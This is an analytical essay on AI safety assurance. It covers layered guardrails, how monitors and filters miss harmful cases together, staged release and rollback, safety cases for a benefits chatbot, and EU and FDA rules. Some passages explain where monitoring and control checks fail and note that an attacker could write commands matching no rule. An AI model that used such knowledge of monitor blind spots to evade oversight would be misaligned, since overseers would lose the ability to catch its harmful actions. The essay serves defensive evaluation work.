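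The hardest objection to assess is that people who fear an alert will stop asking for help. In 2002, Diane Reddy and colleagues published a survey of girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin. 59% said they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents that they wanted prescription contraceptives. The girls were predicting their own behavior, and contraception is a different subject from suicide. But a monitoring system loses much of its value if even a smaller share of its users stop asking for help.

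Suppose that 100 teenagers in danger would confide in a chatbot that never alerts anyone. If the chatbot does alert families, 40 of the teenagers stay silent and the system catches half of the other 60, so it warns 30 families. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the warnings help and on what the 40 lose by staying silent, which might include a hotline number or encouragement to talk to someone they trust. Operators can count the 30 alerts but not the 40 conversations that never happened. If worrying messages fall after alerts launch, teenagers could be safer, or they could have stopped confiding in the chatbot.

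One compromise is to let users choose in advance who would be alerted. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. This respects privacy better than an alert the user never agreed to, and it may be more useful than one that goes to the police. But it does nothing for people who don't name anyone. The woman in Michigan Public's story had confided only in ChatGPT before her death. An alert might have reached someone who could help her, but if she had expected one, she might have told the chatbot nothing.

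### Harm that monitoring cannot undo

Even perfect monitoring allows some harm, because it has to observe a problem before anyone can respond. A rough estimate is:

people harmed before the fix = people exposed per day × chance of harm × (days to notice + days to fix)

If a fault in a chatbot reaches 100,000 people a day and harms one in 10,000, it harms ten people a day. If the operator takes 20 days to notice the fault and five more to fix it, it harms 250 people. Halving the time to notice would spare 100 of them. The operator can later pay the other 150 what they are owed if the harm is an underpayment, but if it is a death, the fix protects only people the fault would have harmed later.

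Some harms are irreversible even when nobody dies. A user who has read dangerous instructions can still use them after a company closes the account. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have copied it, and a company can't make a stranger forget a user's medical history after a leak. In these cases, even an immediate alert after the first failure is of little use to the person affected.

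Whether repayment fully corrects a benefit error often depends on the household. It may be enough for a household with savings, but another may already have missed the rent. Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 accusations the software had made without human involvement, it found that 93% were wrong. By then the state had seized wages and tax refunds. It eventually returned about $21 million, but some of the accused had already gone bankrupt.

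## How are the two stages combined into one case for safety?

No one checked the accusations Michigan's software generated, so its errors went straight to claimants. A second check would have caught some of them, but how many depends on how often it would have missed the same errors.

### What is a second layer worth?

Suppose a guardrail filter misses 5% of harmful cases and a monitor misses 20%. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful cases get past both (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01).

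This assumes that the monitor does as well on cases the filter misses as on others, but those cases are often harder to detect. If the monitor misses 80% of them, 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% get past both, or 40 of the 1,000. The monitor could still score 80% recall in a test on all kinds of harmful cases, because it would catch most of those the filter blocks. Developers should therefore test a monitor on cases that the filter let through.

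*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is dependable enough, so developers need several. But few developers measure how much each technique adds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that everyone recommends layers of safeguards without saying how much each layer contributes.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often checks on AI agents miss dangerous actions, alone and in combination, using 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2% (29 of 560). A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their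 errors were independent. Because that 1.3% is only seven actions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but caught no more of the actions that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns caught a few of those actions, even though it missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself.

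Nobody tried to evade the checks in this experiment, but an attacker who knew the rules could write a command that matched none of them.

### Why do failures coincide?

*SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered guardrails, warns that layers fail together when they share training data, base models, categories of harm or infrastructure. For instance, if a filter and a monitor were trained on the same examples of benefit fraud, both will tend to miss a scheme that those examples don't include.

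A shared definition of harm can be worse. If the written policy covers abuse and fraud but leaves out wrong advice, neither layer will flag an answer that wrongly tells a pensioner they owe nothing. Using two different models won't help, because both apply the policy correctly.

Engineers knew of this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also cites a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

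Some cases are hard for everyone. Yang estimated that this difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method. That range is too wide for an operator to predict how much it would gain by buying its monitor from a different company.

A shared blind spot also limits how much adding layers can help. Suppose 3% of harmful cases fall into a blind spot that every layer shares, and the layers fail independently on the other 97%. A filter and a monitor with the same overall miss rates as before would together miss about 3.35% of harmful cases. A third layer as good as the monitor would reduce this only to 3.06%, and no number of layers could bring it below 3%.

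The second layer is therefore most useful when it works differently from the first. For a benefits chatbot, it could be a person who reads a random sample of conversations, or the office's own records of overpayments. An overpayment appears in those records even if nobody thought to forbid the chatbot answer that caused it.

### How much harm happens before the fix?

In the first example, 1% of harmful cases go unnoticed, but 5% still reach people, because a monitor usually finds harmful cases only after they have reached someone.

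The harm before correction is the daily rate multiplied by the days it takes to detect the problem and respond. Detection itself depends on the daily rate, though. Suppose staff act on the third alert. A monitor with 20% recall needs an average of 3 ÷ 0.20 = 15 harmful cases to raise three alerts, whether those cases take a day or a month to occur. The calculation then becomes:

harm before correction = (alerts needed ÷ monitor's recall) + (daily rate × days to respond)

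The table applies this to a fault that causes ten harmful answers a day at full release, each affecting one person.

| Situation | Harmed before the third alert | Harmed during the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, 20% recall, five-day response | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Full release, 80% recall, five-day response | about 4 | 50 | about 54 |
| Full release, 20% recall, one-day response | 15 | 10 | 25 |
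| Release to 5% of users, 20% recall, five-day response | 15 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

In this example, a much better monitor spares about 11 people and a faster response spares 40. An operator that has already spent heavily on detection may therefore gain more by giving someone the authority to switch the system off at the weekend than by improving the monitor further.

The small release does best but is slow. With one harmful answer every two days, three alerts take 30 days on average. If the operator ended the trial after two weeks, it would have about a five-in-six chance of seeing fewer than three alerts and going ahead with the full release.

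### Passing information both ways

The monitoring team should use the design work to decide what to watch. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of nuclear plants, where engineers define limits on pressure, temperature and flow, and a protection system enforces them without detailed measurements of the core. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar proposal for machines controlled by software that learns, with engineers turning the properties they verified during design into rules that a monitor can check in operation.

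Limits of this kind also help show when test results have gone out of date. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety argument includes a monitor for inputs unlike its training data, because the tests justify confidence only on familiar inputs. A benefits office could similarly track the subjects of the questions its chatbot receives. If 5% of the test questions were about self-employment and the share in live traffic reaches 20%, the overall accuracy score from testing no longer describes the chatbot's accuracy in use.

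Monitoring can in turn improve the next design. Developers can turn confirmed failures into test cases, recalculate the filter's threshold from the measured prevalence, and replace invented conversations in the training data with real ones. Sangfor's filter needed this kind of update within three months of its release.

But retraining a filter on the monitor's alerts can make the two layers fail together more often. Suppose the filter lets 50 of 1,000 harmful cases through and the monitor catches only 10 of them. The developers retrain the filter on those 10, and it learns to block all cases like them. The monitor now raises no alerts, so the system looks safe, but 40 of every 1,000 harmful cases still get through. To avoid this, the developers need some labels that don't depend on the monitor's alerts, such as labels from people who read a random sample of unflagged conversations. They should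 also keep some newly discovered failures out of the training data to test the next version on.

### Releasing in steps

In a trial run often called shadow mode, the new system processes live cases but nobody acts on the results. For example, a new filter can score every message while only the old one blocks anything. Amsterdam's first test of its benefits model was similar. A shadow run shows how many cases the system would flag in real traffic, but not how people would react. Because users and staff don't see the results, the run can't show whether users would rephrase refused questions or whether staff would trust the flags too much.

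The next step is a release to a small group. Choosing this group at random is better than asking for volunteers, who may be more confident with technology and quicker to notice a wrong answer. Random choice also lets the operator compare the group with everyone else. But a release to 5% of claimants may include too few single fathers or Welsh speakers to reveal a problem that affects only them.

Before each step, the operator should write a rollback rule that names a measurement, a limit, an action and a person. For example, a benefits office might decide that the duty manager will restore the previous version the same day if experts confirm in one week that three answers wrongly denied someone a benefit. Agreeing on the rule in advance avoids an argument after alerts arrive, when the people who built the system have a strong incentive to wait for more data.

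Rolling back can cause errors. If the office restores last month's chatbot and guidance, the answers may contain old payment rates. Restoring an agent's previous version doesn't undo what the new version has already done. The monitor described in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) checks preset safety rules after every event. If an agent breaks a rule, the monitor can pause the agent, roll back its work or call a person. It also counts the checks that gave no clear answer, since a rule offers no protection if it can't be evaluated.

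The system needs another test after every change, including changes to the instructions, the filter's threshold or the pages that a chatbot searches. Some changes happen without the operator's knowledge. Yang requested a recent version of Claude Opus but received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the version name recorded with each reply. An operator that doesn't record the version could spend weeks looking for the cause of a change in behaviour.

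*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) describes a prototype that automates part of this. It stores each safety result with a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested, so the old result doesn't carry over to an altered file. Software then combines the results for all the components and blocks any release that doesn't meet a set policy. One example policy requires a score above 0.90 for finding the right passages and above 0.95 for resisting jailbreaks. The software can enforce these thresholds consistently, but people still have to decide whether they are safe enough.

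### A safety case for a benefits chatbot

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight steps in building a critical system, the last of which is the safety case. Engineers first describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work and verify that it works as specified.

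Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. The failures were in the requirements, because engineers had overlooked or underestimated a hazard. For example, before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, engineers had not properly addressed the danger that a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, the aircraft's automatic control software. A safety case can therefore fail because it omits a hazard, even if it treats every hazard it lists rigorously.

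Suppose a benefits office wants to claim that fewer than 50 people a month will lose money because of its chatbot's answers about reporting income. The chatbot answers 20,000 such questions a month. Experts have checked 1,000 of its recent answers and found ten seriously wrong, so the office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. That allows up to 400 seriously wrong answers a month. With that many, the office's claim would hold only if fewer than one in eight cost somebody money.

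The case then depends on four assumptions, each of which needs a monitor:

| Assumption | Evidence before release | What the monitor checks | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% of answers are seriously wrong | Experts' check of 1,000 answers | A new random sample each month, and any change to the official guidance | The chatbot gives only links on the affected subject until it passes a new test |
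| The filter refuses fewer than 1% of honest questions about late reporting | A test on labelled live messages | A weekly sample of refused questions | Staff restore the previous threshold and contact users who left details |
| Fewer than one wrong answer in eight costs somebody money | A small trial with volunteers | Later overpayments and underpayments among users who agreed to the check | The office withdraws answers on the subject and repays what it owes |
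| The office can correct a loss before it causes hardship | Records of past corrections | Days from complaint to repayment | The office makes emergency payments and limits the chatbot to simpler questions |

Developers usually test the first assumption. The third connects the score to harm, and there is little evidence for it before release, as with nearly every published benchmark. Writing the case makes the office state a number that monitoring can prove wrong, though it doesn't strengthen the evidence available before release. If one in four wrong answers costs somebody money, there could be 100 losses a month, and the claim would fail even though accuracy is still above 98%.

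The office should also treat missing data as a failure. If the overpayment records stop arriving, the office no longer knows whether the third assumption is true. Someone who didn't build the chatbot should also look for hazards that the table leaves out. For example, none of the four monitors would reveal that people who read little English were misunderstanding correct answers, unless the office recorded who those people were.

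### Which risks should each stage carry?

Developers should deal with irreversible harms mainly before release, since monitoring can't undo them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to biological weapons and loss of control over AI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Older industries gradually became safer by learning from their accidents, but a global or irreversible accident may leave no chance to learn. Often the surest protection is to limit what the system can do. For example, a chatbot with no access to claimants' files can't reveal them.

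Monitoring is better suited to harms that depend on context or develop slowly. No test before release can include next year's benefit rules or show whether people will gradually stop reading the official guidance because they trust the chatbot. Fairness also depends partly on monitoring, because Amsterdam's model showed one pattern of bias in testing and another in its pilot. Monitoring fairness is possible only if someone arranges at the design stage to record outcomes for each group.

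The hardest risks to address are irreversible and depend on context, such as a chatbot's effect on a suicidal person over several weeks of conversation. Tests before release can't reproduce those conversations, and an alert from monitoring may come too late. Neither stage is sufficient for these risks, so the developer should restrict the release. It could have trained staff follow the conversations of a small, consenting group as they happen, or leave out the feature until it can study the effects safely.

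### Is monitoring an excuse for early release?

There are good reasons to distrust a hurried company's promise to watch its product closely and fix any problems later. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They looked for paired thresholds, which require a company to show a given level of protection or pause if a model reaches a given level of danger. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions such as pausing. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

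These scores measure what the companies had put in writing by 2025. A company could behave better or worse than its document, and some have revised their frameworks since. But an outsider can't hold a company to a commitment that leaves every important decision open.

The objection doesn't show that developers should wait until tests settle everything, because some questions can't be answered before release, however long the delay. The decision should depend on whether the operator can tolerate being wrong. Before release, the operator should estimate how much harm faults would do before they were corrected, using pessimistic figures for the fault rate and the monitor's recall. If the estimate is 65 people underpaid for a few days, an office that can repay them quickly might reasonably go ahead. It should wait if those people would instead be wrongly accused of fraud, even if it promises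 close monitoring.

The strength of evidence needed before release also depends on whether people can avoid the system. Someone who dislikes a commercial chatbot can stop using it, but a claimant can't take their claim to another benefits office. A public body therefore needs stronger evidence than a company with an optional product.

### Runtime assurance in theory and practice

Participants in an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 later published ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One of them, runtime assurance, is that an agent in use should keep the properties its developers validated before release, even as its inputs and surroundings change. This is harder for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent can store information from one session and use it in the next. After a month, it may behave differently than it did when it passed the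 tests, even though nobody has changed its code.

Developers should save copies of the agent's memory so that staff can restore an earlier state, and should check new information before the agent stores it permanently. The organisation using the agent should set the limits at which someone will step in. Monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on its reports. The participants acknowledged that the evidence behind the ten principles varies considerably.

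Research that joins the two stages is still uncommon. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, first published July 2026) reviewed 262 papers on testing agents and similar systems. It found that most work on monitoring describes a local safeguard and does not connect requirements, simulation, evidence from use and a safety argument that an auditor could check.

| Kind of evidence | Papers that contribute it |
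|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 183 |
| Monitors that act while the system runs | 58 |
| Safety cases and similar arguments | 31 |
| Detection of drift after release, leading to re-testing or rollback | 11 |

A paper can appear in more than one row. Of the 105 papers mainly about how agents behave, 97 contributed a benchmark and none contributed a safety case. Only 54 of the 262 papers studied systems in a real environment, while 175 used simulations.

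These figures count papers, so they don't show how many companies combine the two stages without publishing. One researcher chose which papers to include, and the database that supplied the most records was searched with its own, broader query. Working examples also exist outside this group. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes ACR Assess-AI, which monitors medical imaging software at several healthcare facilities. Specialists review the automatic results and investigate problems.

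### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for the two stages. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to look for and correct biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse information about a system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still complies with the Act. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so it would probably cover a model like Amsterdam's.

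The EU has postponed many of these duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

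It is less clear whether the new dates apply to the monitoring duty in Article 72. A&O Shearman describes them as applying to Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 10 but not Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the monitoring duty as applying to some product-related systems since 2 August 2026. Some providers may therefore have to monitor their systems before the rules on training data take effect.

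In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission for a significant change. This suits AI badly because developers may want to retrain a model several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve a set of changes in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the expected changes, explains how it will retrain and test each new version, sets the results each version must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software reads chest scans could get approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that recall on a separate test set doesn't fall. If a version misses the target, the company can't release it under the plan.

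Mirto and colleagues note that the agency's guidance on these plans is final, while its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft. The plans join the two stages more closely than the AI Act does, because they set the test for a future version before anyone builds that version.

Neither the two articles nor the change plans require a company to prove that its chosen metric predicts harm. Under the AI Act, a provider could equalise a fairness measure before release, show afterwards that it stayed equal, and never learn how the investigations affected people. The American agency may demand clinical evidence when it first authorises a device, which is closer to measuring what happens to patients, but under a change plan, later versions only have to meet performance targets the agency has already accepted.

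European law comes closest to demanding proof in its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The recital that explains the ban lists measures from both stages, including data cleaning, guardrails and the detection of abuse. They count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Proof is easier to demand here than for a benefits chatbot, because the image is itself the harm, and a tester can count the images a system produces without tracking what happens to people afterwards.
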